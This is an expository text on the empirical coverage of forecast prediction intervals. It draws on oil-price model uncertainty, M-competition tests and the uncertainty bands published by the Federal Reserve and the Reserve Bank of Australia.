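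### Ten models of the oil price

In Draper's main example, the choice of model contributed more uncertainty to a forecast than the errors of any one model did. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, which set inputs such as supply, demand and economic growth. They described one scenario, the "reference", as a plausible median case.

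The ten reference forecasts of the 1986 oil price averaged about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied a 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. According to a source Draper cites, governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

Draper then recalculated the uncertainty using all twelve scenarios. The method was to give each scenario a probability, weight the ten models equally, and add a normal error around every individual forecast. The resulting distribution has a mean of $46 and a variance of 895, which comes from three sources:

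- 354 from differences between scenarios;
- 363 from differences between models within a scenario;
- 178 from the error a model would make even with the right inputs.

Only the last of these corresponds to the sigma_h of a normal interval, and it makes up 20 percent of the total. A forecaster who counted only that part would use a standard deviation of 13 instead of 30. The 20 percent depends partly on an assumption, because the Stanford group had not estimated the errors of individual models and Draper set each standard deviation at 25 percent of the forecast. Draper considered values from 5 to 30 percent, which would keep the share between 1 and 26 percent.

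The wider distribution's central 90 percent interval, $20 to $92, would still have missed the actual price of $13, which lies just below the distribution's 1st percentile. Draper claims only that the actual price was unlikely under this distribution but not out of the question, and that people relying on it would have hedged more. Draper also notes that one of the neglected scenarios resembled what happened, though even the lowest scenario average for 1986 was $29.

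Chatfield's summary of this case is often repeated, but it differs from Draper's paper. Chatfield writes that the models gave intervals for the 1990 price and that none of them contained the actual price. Draper's calculation is for 1986, and the band of $27 to $51 comes from the spread of the ten point forecasts.

### Structural change

Structural change is a change in the process that generates the series, so a model that described the past correctly no longer describes the future. The level may jump, the trend may change slope, the shocks may become larger, or the series may start to depend on its past differently. The change can be gradual or sudden. Chatfield's examples of sudden change are the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, which altered many economic variables at once.

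Suppose a competitor opens next door to the shop in November and takes away 20 units of sales a month. At the end of September, the shop's 95 percent interval for December was 104 ± 17. The December error is now the sum of three monthly shocks minus 20, so the interval has only about a 36 percent chance of containing December's sales. The residuals from January to September include no such loss because there was no competitor then, so estimating sigma more carefully from those months or using an error distribution with a better shape would not have helped.

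How long the error lasts depends on the method. The naive method recovers as soon as November's sales arrive, because it forecasts from the new level. If the forecast is instead the average of the past 60 months, with each new month added to the average, it would still be almost 17 units too high a year after the change. This is another reason to difference the series. A model of changes treats a jump in level as one large shock, whereas a model with a fixed average keeps forecasting a return to the old level.

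Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, describe a compromise for models in levels that adds the latest residual to the next forecast. If the level has just shifted, the residual contains the shift, and the correction removes most of it from the forecast error. If nothing has changed, the correction only adds noise, raising the forecast error variance by sigma². They therefore capped the correction and added only half of it. One-step-ahead forecasts improved for yearly, quarterly, daily and hourly series, but gains and losses were similar for monthly and weekly series.

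### Can an interval allow for breaks?

Chatfield writes that no method of computing forecasts or intervals is likely to succeed when the underlying structure changes suddenly. Draper asks how much probability a forecaster should have given to the 1973 oil embargo several years before it happened. Draper sees no way to decide how much probability to reserve for an "other" category, or which oil prices to attach it to.

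Castle and colleagues describe economic series as subject to regular small shocks and to intermittent large shocks and breaks, from causes such as financial crises, trade wars and policy changes. A forecaster can't know when the next large shock or break will come, but can learn from past data how often they come and how large they are. Castle and colleagues fitted their model to the yearly and quarterly series among the 100,000 in the M4 competition. The 2.6 million residuals were close to normal within two standard deviations and had heavier tails beyond that.

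In data simulated to imitate the yearly series, about one year in a hundred brings an extra shock of more than five standard deviations that permanently moves the level. If a forecaster knows the standard deviation of the ordinary shocks but ignores the rare ones, nominal 95 percent intervals cover 94 percent of outcomes one year ahead and 91 percent six years ahead. Including the rare shocks makes the standard deviation 16 percent larger and raises coverage to 97 percent at one year and 95 percent at six. This restores average coverage, but when a rare shock occurs within the forecast period, more than half of the six-year intervals still miss the outcome.

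A single series rarely contains enough information to estimate this allowance. With 28 years of data, there is a 75 percent chance that the history contains no large shock. Castle and colleagues estimated theirs by holding back the end of every series and measuring how much wider the intervals had to be. For yearly data, they add 0.25 × h/T to the standard deviation of the log forecast, where T is the length of the series. With 28 observations, yearly shocks of 6 percent and a random walk in logs, this raises sigma_6 by about a third, from 0.147 to 0.20.

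The intervals they submitted to the competition used an earlier version of this approach, with a nominal level of 90 percent. Overall coverage was within 0.7 percentage points of nominal, though coverage of the hourly intervals was almost 5 points off. The formula above came after the competition ended, and overall coverage of its 95 percent intervals was within half a point of nominal.

These are averages over series that, as Castle and colleagues note, cover different periods. A company forecasting a thousand products has a harder problem, because one recession can hit all of them in the same month. Even if the allowance is right over many years, most of the company's intervals may fail together. In 2009, for example, growth in both the UK and Spain fell below Helske and Nyblom's intervals.

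## Coverage measured on large collections of time series

Unlike in a simulation, nobody knows which process generated a real time series. Limited data, non-normal errors, a wrong model and structural change may all reduce coverage at once. To measure their combined effect, researchers compute intervals for hundreds or thousands of real series and count how many outcomes fall inside. Most of these tests use data from the M competitions, forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982.

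### How a coverage test works

These tests usually hold out the end of each series and forecast all of it from a single origin. The first M-competition held out the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. It had 1,001 series (181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly), so it held out 13,816 observations in total.

The test is fair only if the outcomes have no influence on the intervals. A live competition ensures this because the organisers withhold the outcomes until entries close, but later reruns on the same data have no such safeguard. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, advise care in comparing their method with competition entries because, unlike the entrants, they had access to the outcomes. For large neural networks trained on many series, the training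 data may even include the outcomes. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate such networks, in which only about 6 percent had never appeared in any network's training data.

The 13,816 outcomes are not independent, because forecast errors from the same origin share shocks. For a random walk, the errors h and k steps ahead have a correlation of √(h/k), where h is the shorter horizon. This correlation is 0.96 for 12 and 13 months and 0.58 for 6 and 18 months. One large shock soon after the origin can therefore put most of the later outcomes outside their intervals.

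Outcomes from the same series can fall inside or outside their intervals together, which makes a test's measure of coverage less precise. Suppose 78.2 percent of the 13,816 outcomes fall inside. The standard error would be 0.35 percentage points if the outcomes were independent, and 1.4 points if all the outcomes of a series fell inside or outside together. The actual standard error is somewhere between these values, and in either case 78.2 percent is far below 95 percent. With only 111 series, the standard error is between about 1 and 4 points, so small differences between groups of series may be due to chance.

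These figures still rest on the assumption that the series are independent, but a recession can affect many of them in the same year. Castle and colleagues moved the forecast origin through the 100,000 series of the M4 competition and found that coverage fluctuated, perhaps more than they had expected.

Average coverage can also hide opposite faults at different horizons. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Card forecasts for M4*, found that their model's standard intervals for the M4 competition's yearly series were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead.

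### The interval score

Coverage takes no account of width. A forecaster could give an absurdly wide interval for 19 series out of 20 and an absurdly narrow one for the last, and still have 95 percent coverage. Researchers therefore often use the interval score as well, which is

width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome lies outside the interval),

where α is the nominal miss rate. For a 95 percent interval α is 0.05, so each unit outside the interval adds 40 to the score. Lower scores are better.

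For the shop's December sales, the correct interval of 104 ± 17 contained the actual value of 118, so its score is its width, 34. October's margin of 9.8 gives a width of only 19.6, but the upper limit of 113.8 is 4.2 units below actual sales, so the score is 19.6 + 40 × 4.2, or about 188. If sales had been 110, the narrow interval would have had the better score, so the score is informative only as an average over many forecasts.

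With a penalty factor of 40, the average score is lowest when 2.5 percent of outcomes fall on each side of the interval, as a correct 95 percent interval requires. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the score, but it also removes 40 whenever the outcome lies well above the limit. The increase therefore lowers the average score as long as outcomes exceed the limit more than once in 40 times, or 2.5 percent of the time. The same argument applies to the lower limit.

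To put large and small series on a common scale, the M4 competition divided each score by the average absolute change in the series over a fixed period. This period was one year for quarterly and monthly data, one day for hourly data, and one time step for yearly, weekly and daily data. The organisers scored the submitted intervals as 95 percent intervals, but Doornik and colleagues submitted 90 percent intervals because these had done marginally better on yearly data in their own tests. They found out after submitting that this was not true at other frequencies.

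### Gardner's test

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, tested exponential smoothing with a damped trend on the data from the first M-competition. He fitted the model once to each series, made forecasts throughout the fitting data at every horizon from one step to the longest, and computed the variance of the errors at each horizon. He used these variances instead of a formula for sigma_h.

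Undercoverage in this test therefore can't come from a wrong formula for how errors grow with the horizon. The estimates of sigma_h can still be too small, because they are based on errors from the same data Gardner used to fit the model.

Normal 95 percent intervals contained 79.1 percent of outcomes for a sample of 111 series and 78.2 percent for the full set of 1,001. Normal 90 percent intervals contained 72.9 and 72.7 percent. The table shows coverage of the 95 percent intervals by horizon. Its last column gives the coverage of a wider interval based on Chebyshev's inequality.

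| Steps ahead | Series remaining (of 1,001) | Normal, 111 series | Normal, 1,001 series | Chebyshev, 1,001 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 1,001 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 98.0 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 96.1 |
| 6 | 1,001 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 93.3 |
| 7 | 820 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| 9 | 617 | 80.9 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| 12 | 617 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 97.7 |
| 18 | 617 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 95.5 |
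| All | | 79.1 | 78.2 | 96.4 |

Average coverage of the normal intervals falls from 86 to 72 percent over the first six forecast steps. It then rises because the yearly series, which had by far the lowest coverage, have only six held-out observations and drop out of the average. The quarterly series drop out after step 8.

Gardner's figures for the 111 series are detailed enough to remove this effect. Without the yearly series, normal intervals covered about 85 percent of outcomes over the first six steps and 77 percent after that. For the monthly series alone, coverage was about 83 percent over the first eight months and 78 percent over the next ten. So coverage declines with the horizon, but much of the shortfall already exists in the first few steps.

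The next table breaks down the 111 series by frequency and by the number of observations used for fitting. The coverage figures are averages over all horizons.

| Group | Series | Forecasts | Normal 95 percent | Chebyshev 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 20 | 120 | 63.3 | 83.3 |
| Quarterly | 23 | 184 | 71.7 | 95.7 |
| Monthly | 68 | 1,224 | 80.3 | 95.9 |
| Under 20 observations | 17 | 110 | 57.3 | 82.7 |
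| 20–29 | 6 | 40 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| 30–39 | 16 | 204 | 81.4 | 95.6 |
| 40–49 | 13 | 204 | 76.0 | 98.5 |
| 50–59 | 16 | 216 | 80.1 | 95.8 |
| Over 60 | 43 | 754 | 79.8 | 95.4 |

On average, yearly series had 19.7 observations for fitting, quarterly series 38.4 and monthly series 68.4. Gardner attributes the poor yearly results to series that were too short to fit an adequate model. The 63.3 percent coverage for yearly series comes from only 20 series, so the true coverage could well be ten points higher or lower. Coverage was similar for seasonal series (77.8 percent) and nonseasonal series (79.2 percent).

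Coverage of the normal intervals does not improve with series length beyond 20 observations. Estimation error could still have mattered for the longer series, because these were mostly monthly, with longer horizons and more seasonal terms to estimate. In simulations by Snyder and colleagues, plug-in intervals from a correctly specified seasonal model covered 79 percent of outcomes with 36 quarterly observations and 85 percent with 72 monthly ones. Gardner's coverage for quarterly and monthly series is only five to seven points lower. Limited data could therefore explain more than half of the shortfall, although about half of Gardner's series were not seasonal.

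### The Chebyshev interval

Gardner's alternative keeps the measured standard deviations and replaces the normal multiplier with one from Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value more than E standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/E². For a 95 percent interval, setting 1/E² to 0.05 gives a multiplier of √20, or 4.47, instead of 1.96, which makes the interval 2.3 times as wide as the normal one. For a 90 percent interval, the multiplier is √10, or 3.16, instead of 1.64.

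These intervals covered 95.8 percent of outcomes for the 111 series and 96.4 percent for the 1,001. The 90 percent versions covered 90.8 and 91.8 percent.

If the errors were normal and Gardner's standard deviations correct, a multiplier of 4.47 would cover more than 99.99 percent of outcomes. Coverage came out near 95 percent because the multiplier was too large and the standard deviations were too small, and the two happened to offset each other. Gardner gives much the same explanation and warns that the method may not do as well on other data. For the yearly series, coverage was only 83 percent. The inequality guarantees at least 95 percent when the forecast is unbiased and the standard deviation is right, so this suggests that the forecasts were biased, the standard deviations were wrong, or both.

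Gardner could not have fixed the normal intervals by multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor. If the errors were normal, coverage of 79.1 percent would imply a true standard deviation 1.56 times the estimate, and 0.4 percent of outcomes would lie outside the Chebyshev intervals. The actual share was 4.2 percent. The errors therefore had much heavier tails than a single factor allows, probably because the estimates were nearly right for some series and far too small for others.

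One of Gardner's examples is a quarterly series with a weak seasonal pattern and an unstable trend. The trend changed drastically after the 56 quarters used for fitting. The normal intervals contained only three of the next eight values, while the Chebyshev intervals contained all eight.

In units of the true standard deviation, a correct 95 percent interval for normal errors has an average interval score of 4.7, the lowest possible. If the forecaster's standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.56, the normal interval averages 6.5 and the Chebyshev interval 5.8. If the standard deviation is right, the Chebyshev interval is so wide that it averages 8.9, almost twice the lowest possible score. The Chebyshev interval is therefore worth using only if there is good reason to think the standard deviation is much too small.

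### Other tests on the M-competition series

Gardner reports a similar result from Lusk and Belhadjali (1986), who re-examined the same 111 series with ARMA models (ARIMA models without differencing). The 95 percent intervals from these models contained only about 80 percent of outcomes. Since two quite different families of models had nearly the same coverage, the shortfall is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of exponential smoothing.

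Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues also used the 1,001 series in *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987). They found undercoverage on held-out data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Coverage was 83 percent one step ahead and 74 percent six steps ahead, close to Gardner's 86 and 72 percent.

Hyndman's coverage range of 71 to 87 percent for exponential smoothing comes from a 2002 paper. An earlier version, *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000), describes how each method corresponds to a statistical model, so software can calculate how well each model fits, choose one automatically and compute its prediction intervals. Hyndman and colleagues applied this approach to the series of the M-competition and its successor, M3. In *Prediction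 intervals too narrow*, Hyndman explains that the coverage range comes from held-out samples.

Hyndman's intervals used formulas for sigma_h, while Gardner's used the spread of h-step errors measured on the fitting data. Gardner's overall coverage of 78 to 79 percent is in the middle of Hyndman's range, so measuring the spread this way evidently did not correct the undercoverage.

### Tourism series

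Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2011) ran a forecasting competition on tourism data, with 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series. Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, compared intervals on these series with those on the M and M3 series.

For the seasonal tourism data, both monthly and quarterly, the exponential smoothing intervals had coverage close to or above the nominal level. In M3 this was true only of the monthly series, and in the first M-competition it was never true. Ellis concludes that subject area affects coverage. Tourism series often have strong, regular seasonal patterns, which may make them easier to model, but the three collections could also differ in series length and in how turbulent the held-out years were.

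Coverage was poor for the yearly series throughout. Ellis also tried a deliberately conservative interval, running from the lowest to the highest limit given by any of the combined models. Even this covered too few outcomes for non-seasonal data in all three competitions, at both the 80 and the 95 percent level. Ellis also confirmed earlier findings that coverage was worse for less frequent data.

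Undercoverage is therefore not universal, but a forecaster with a new series usually can't tell in advance whether it will behave like the monthly tourism data or the M-competition data.

### The M4 competition

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a much larger contest, which asked for prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. The organisers drew its 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000, according to *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020). The 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly and 48,000 monthly series had the same horizons as before. The other 5,000 were weekly, daily or hourly, with horizons of 13, 14 and 48 steps. Of more than 50 valid entries, only 18 included intervals for all the series.

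The organisers' benchmark for intervals was ETS, software that automatically selects an exponential smoothing model. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) describes the ETS intervals as based on a normal distribution, so they are normal intervals in the sense used here. They ranked fourth on the interval score, ahead of most entries that included intervals.

Wang and colleagues list the leading results for the yearly, quarterly and monthly series. The table gives the interval score for all three frequencies combined and the gap, in percentage points, between actual coverage and 95 percent. The published gaps have no sign, so a gap of 1.6 could mean coverage of 93.4 or 96.6 percent.

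| Entry | Interval score | Gap, yearly | Gap, quarterly | Gap, monthly | Gap, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 13.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Doornik and colleagues | 14.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| ETS benchmark | 15.0 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 15.1 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

The ETS benchmark's coverage was within two points of 95 percent for quarterly and monthly series. For yearly series the gap was 11.1 points, which must be a shortfall because coverage can't exceed 100 percent, so the intervals covered 83.9 percent of outcomes. The gaps for Doornik and colleagues look large because they used 90 percent intervals.

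Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won the competition with a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods, and Montero-Manso and colleagues combined several methods. The University of Nicosia, which organised the competition, said these were the first methods it knew of to specify 95 percent intervals correctly instead of considerably underestimating the uncertainty. Their coverage was close to 95 percent at each of the three frequencies, which is stronger evidence than a good average across them. Smyl's intervals also had interval scores 32 percent better than the benchmark's for yearly series and 13 percent better for monthly ones, so their coverage did not come from extra width alone.

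Wang and colleagues computed interval scores for eight standard methods on the same data, and ETS did unusually well. It scored 15.0, compared with 18.5 for automatically chosen ARIMA models and 23.5 for the naive method (lower is better). The point forecasts of ETS and ARIMA were almost equally accurate, with average scaled errors of 1.606 and 1.600, so the difference must come mainly from the intervals. For 80 percent intervals, where the penalty for each unit by which an observation falls outside the interval is 10 instead of 40, the scores were much closer, at 8.6 for ETS and 9.0 for ARIMA.

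### Reruns of the standard models

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting*, reran ETS, ARIMA and Theta on all 100,000 series and measured the coverage of 95 percent intervals, letting software choose the version of each model. Theta typically adds half the slope of a fitted trend line to simple exponential smoothing. They also report only the absolute gaps between actual and nominal coverage, but the direction can be worked out.

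The overall gap is the absolute value of the average signed gap over all series. For all three standard methods, it equals the average of the absolute gaps at the separate frequencies, weighted by the number of series. The gaps must therefore all have the same sign, because gaps of opposite sign would partly cancel. The yearly gaps are between 11 and 26 points, and coverage can exceed 95% by at most 5 points, so the yearly gaps are shortfalls and the others must be too. Subtracting each gap from 95 gives the actual coverage.

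| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily and hourly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 84.1 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 90.7 |
| ARIMA | 72.4 | 86.9 | 90.9 | 92.2 | 85.8 |
| Theta | 69.4 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 89.8 | 81.4 |

The results depend on the software as well as the method. Zhu and colleagues' quarterly ETS intervals have a coverage gap of 3.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the competition's own benchmark, and their interval scores are also worse.

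Theta has the lowest coverage at every frequency. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the R software's version of the method computes sigma_h with the simple smoothing formula. This formula makes no allowance for error in the estimated slope, which may explain the low coverage.

Pooling can make a result look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues' own method has an overall gap of only 0.18 points, but its gap for yearly series is 1.70 points. By the same arithmetic, the gaps at the other frequencies have the opposite sign and partly cancel the yearly gap.

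Their comparison also shows that coverage should be read together with the interval score. Overall coverage for DeepTCN, a neural network, was within 0.8 points of 95 percent, far closer than for ETS, but its interval score was 34.0, much worse than the 18.3 for ETS. DeepAR, another neural network, did poorly on both, with coverage of about 74 percent and a score of 38.4. For weekly, daily and hourly data, ETS had coverage of 94.4 percent and a score of 60.0, while ARIMA had coverage of 92.2 percent and a much better score of 37.4. The ETS intervals at these frequencies must have been very wide for some series or missed by very large amounts.

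The coverage of standard intervals was closer to 95 percent on two collections of hourly data. Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to 720 hours of data from each of 321 electricity-use series and 862 road-traffic series, then forecast the next 96 hours. Coverage was above or below 95 percent by 0.5 to 3.9 percentage points for electricity and 0.9 to 4.8 points for traffic. All the forecasts used the same length of history, which contained 30 daily cycles.

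Zaborowski and colleagues took the 14,407 monthly M4 series that had at least 324 observations (27 years) and had not been constant for the last six years. They forecast each of the final twelve months from one to twelve months ahead, and scored the whole forecast distributions instead of measuring coverage. Replacing the normal distribution with one based on past errors improved the average score for every model and method they tried, but by at most 4.6 percent, so the standard normal distributions were not far behind the alternatives on these long series. Because the score averages over the whole distribution, it could hide larger faults in the tails.

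### Comparing the studies

The table lists coverage for real series. All the intervals either use the normal distribution or are the standard output of forecasting software. The figures are averages over the horizons tested unless the table gives a horizon.

| Study | Data | Method | Nominal | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues | M, 1,001 series | Several | 95 | 83 at one step, 74 at six |
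| Lusk and Belhadjali | M, 111 series | ARMA | 95 | About 80 |
| Gardner | M, 111 series | Damped-trend smoothing | 90 | 72.9 |
| Gardner | M, 111 series | Damped-trend smoothing | 95 | 79.1 |
| Gardner | M, 1,001 series | Damped-trend smoothing | 90 | 72.7 |
| Gardner | M, 1,001 series | Damped-trend smoothing | 95 | 78.2 |
| Hyndman and colleagues, 2002 | M and M3 | Exponential smoothing | 95 | 71 to 87 |
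| Ellis | Tourism, 793 monthly and quarterly series | Exponential smoothing | 80 and 95 | At or above nominal |
| Wang and colleagues | M4, 23,000 yearly series | ETS benchmark | 95 | 83.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | M4, 100,000 series | ETS | 95 | 90.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | M4, 100,000 series | ARIMA | 95 | 85.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | M4, 100,000 series | Theta | 95 | 81.4 |

The overall figures are not quite comparable, because Gardner's average weights every outcome equally and Zhu and colleagues' weights every series equally. A monthly series has 18 outcomes and a yearly one has 6, so weighting by outcome gives yearly data less influence. With that weighting, coverage on M4 would be about 92 percent for ETS and 88 percent for ARIMA.

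This widens the gap between the M and M4 results. Gardner's yearly, quarterly and monthly intervals covered 63, 72 and 80 percent of outcomes, while the ETS intervals in the 2026 rerun covered 84, 91 and 93 percent. Gardner used a different model, but ETS belongs to the family that Hyndman tested on the M and M3 data, where coverage was between 71 and 87 percent. The difference in data therefore probably explains much of the improvement.

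Longer series are one likely reason. In M4, 30 percent of the 48,000 monthly series have at least 324 observations, whereas the monthly series in Gardner's sample averaged 68. Yearly series remained a problem in M4, where some have only 13 observations for forecasting the next six years.

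## Coverage of published economic and energy forecasts

In the M-competition tests, software produced every forecast, and anyone can rerun it for any past date. Staff at central banks and government agencies combine several models with surveys, news and judgement, so nobody can write down the shock weights or derive a formula for sigma_h. These institutions can instead use their past forecasts to measure how large their errors have been at each horizon.

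### Intervals from a forecaster's own record

Suppose a bank's last five one-year-ahead inflation forecasts had errors of +0.5, −1.0, +0.2, +1.3 and −0.4 percentage points. The squares average 0.63, so the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is 0.79. The bank uses this as its estimate of sigma_h and multiplies it by 1.04, the normal multiplier for a 70 percent interval. If the new forecast is 2.5 percent, the interval is 2.5 ± 0.82, or 1.7 to 3.3 percent.

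These errors come from forecasts made under real conditions, so unlike a model's residuals they include the effects of wrong models, bad judgement and changes in the economy. But the record is short, and the next few years may not resemble it.

Partly for that reason, institutions often publish 70 percent intervals instead of 95 percent ones. When the RMSE is estimated from 20 independent normal errors, an interval of ±1 RMSE covers 67 percent of outcomes instead of 68, and one of ±1.96 RMSE covers 94 percent instead of 95. With only five errors, coverage falls to 64 and 89 percent, so the wider interval loses more. The wider interval also depends more on the errors being normal far from the centre, where a short record contains almost no data.

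The European Central Bank published a forecast range with a total width of twice its mean absolute error, after excluding outliers. If errors are normal, the mean absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations, so the range covers 57.5 percent of outcomes. Excluding outliers narrows the range, which lowers its coverage if similar errors happen again.

### The Federal Reserve

The policy committee of the US Federal Reserve publishes its members' economic projections four times a year. Since late 2007 it has also published the typical size of past forecast errors, using a method that Reifschneider and Tulip (2007) describe in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors*. The committee's own record was too short, because for many years it forecast at most a year and a half ahead, and it had changed its measure of inflation several times. The method therefore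 pools six sources: the committee, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two surveys of private forecasters. For each horizon and quarter of publication, it calculates each source's RMSE over the previous 20 years and averages the six results.

The table gives results from Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, for forecasts published in the third quarter. The errors are for 1996 to 2015, in percentage points.

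| Variable | Current year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.26 | 1.96 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.31 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.54 | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.63 |

If the committee forecasts 5 percent unemployment three years ahead, the ±1 RMSE band runs from about 3 to 7 percent. A 95 percent normal interval would run from 1.2 to 8.8 percent, which covers almost every unemployment rate the country is likely to have. The errors for growth and inflation level off after about a year, as forecast errors do for a series that returns to its average. At long horizons the growth errors are larger than growth's standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the forecasts explained little or none of its variation.

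A band of one root mean squared error (RMSE) on either side of the forecast covers 68 percent of outcomes if the errors are normal and unbiased. The Federal Reserve rounds this to 70 percent. Reifschneider and Tulip counted how many of the errors from 1996 to 2015 fell within one RMSE, at horizons from 0 to 13 quarters. Depending on the horizon, the share was 63 to 78 percent for growth, 73 to 85 percent for unemployment, 55 to 84 percent for inflation, and 55 to 83 percent for the interest rate. They found few statistically significant differences from 68 percent.

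This is a weak test because they calculated the RMSE from the same errors. It checks the shape of the distribution but not whether the band would have been wide enough for new outcomes. The high share for unemployment probably reflects heavy tails from a few huge errors after the 2008 financial crisis.

The interest rate forecasts were also biased. Thirteen quarters ahead, the actual rate averaged 1.8 percentage points below the forecast, and this bias accounts for almost half of the mean squared error. The band contained 55 percent of the outcomes, and the rest fell below it. Reifschneider and Tulip nevertheless recommend centring the band on the forecast, since forecasters should learn from a repeated mistake.

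For the committee's own forecasts from late 2007 to 2015, the band contained 72 percent of outcomes for growth, 78 percent for unemployment and 75 percent for inflation. These rates look good, but the band was again based on errors from 1996 to 2015, a period that includes the financial crisis.

Tulip and Wallace (2012), in *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts*, discuss the first uncertainty band published by the US Federal Open Market Committee. In November 2007 the midpoint of the committee's projections for unemployment at the end of 2010 was 4.8 percent, with an RMSE of 1.1. Unemployment reached 9.6 percent, an error of 4.4 RMSEs. If forecast errors were normal with that standard deviation, one this large would occur once in 80,000 forecasts. The RMSE at that horizon calculated from 1996 to 2015 errors, which forecasters in 2007 did not have, is 1.9. With that RMSE, the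 same error is 2.5 RMSEs and would occur about once in 90 forecasts.

In every set of projections from October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority of the committee's members judged growth and unemployment to be more uncertain than the historical record implied. The committee publishes those judgements in words, next to the numbers, so the judgements did not widen the band.

A single shock can greatly change a 20-year error record. If 19 annual errors have an RMSE of 1 and the next error is 5, the RMSE over the 20 years rises to 1.5. The intervals are then about 50% wider until that year drops out of the window two decades later. The band is too narrow when the shock arrives and possibly too wide for many years afterwards. The June 2025 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) still used a symmetric band based on the previous 20 years, which now include both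 the financial crisis and the pandemic.

Pooling six forecasters adds little information because their errors are highly correlated, typically at 0.85 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.9, six forecasters provide about as much information on the average error as 1.1 independent ones.

### The Reserve Bank of Australia

Tulip and Wallace applied the same idea to the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), using its forecasts from 1993, when it began to target inflation, to 2011. They used percentiles of the absolute errors instead of a normal multiplier. If 70 percent of past errors were smaller than 0.79 points in absolute value, the 70 percent interval is the forecast ±0.79 points. The table compares the half-widths of these intervals with those of normal intervals, in percentage points, for forecasts seven quarters ahead. Underlying inflation is a measure that reduces the influence of extreme price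 changes.

| Variable | RMSE | 70 percent, from percentiles | 90 percent, from percentiles | 90 percent, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying inflation | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.27 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| GDP growth | 1.39 | 1.45 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.46 | 1.60 |

The two 90 percent columns differ by less than 10 percent in either direction, so a normal distribution describes these errors well enough up to that level. Tulip and Wallace say the fit is harder to judge beyond it, because 19 years of data contain very few once-in-a-generation surprises.

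Percentiles require no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but they are less stable in small samples. Tulip and Wallace simulated 100,000 error records like the RBA's for underlying inflation. The 68th percentile of the absolute errors varied about a fifth more from sample to sample than the RMSE.

Few forecast errors are available at long horizons. For underlying inflation there are 57 at six quarters, 36 at seven, 22 at eight and 10 at nine, because the RBA only gradually extended how far ahead it forecast. Successive errors also share most of their shocks. Tulip and Wallace left out horizons beyond eight quarters for this reason.

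The intervals are wide. In February 2012, the 90 percent interval for GDP growth over the year to the end of 2013 ran from 0.9 to 5.7 percent, which includes both a weak economy and a boom. This width reflects the RBA's past growth forecasts, which had been no more accurate than predicting the historical average. Three quarters ahead they were somewhat less accurate, with an RMSE of 1.44 against 1.28 for the historical average.

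### The inflation shock of 2021 and 2022

Tulip and Wallace did not test their intervals on later data, but the RBA's reviews of its own forecasts allow a rough check. In August 2021 the RBA expected underlying inflation of about 1.5 percent over the year to September 2022. It was actually 6.1 percent, according to the RBA's *What Explains Recent Inflation Forecast Errors?* (2022). Tulip and Wallace's 90 percent interval at that horizon is ±1.14 points, which gives a range of 0.4 to 2.6 percent around the forecast. The error of 4.6 points was four times that margin and 7.5 times the RMSE.

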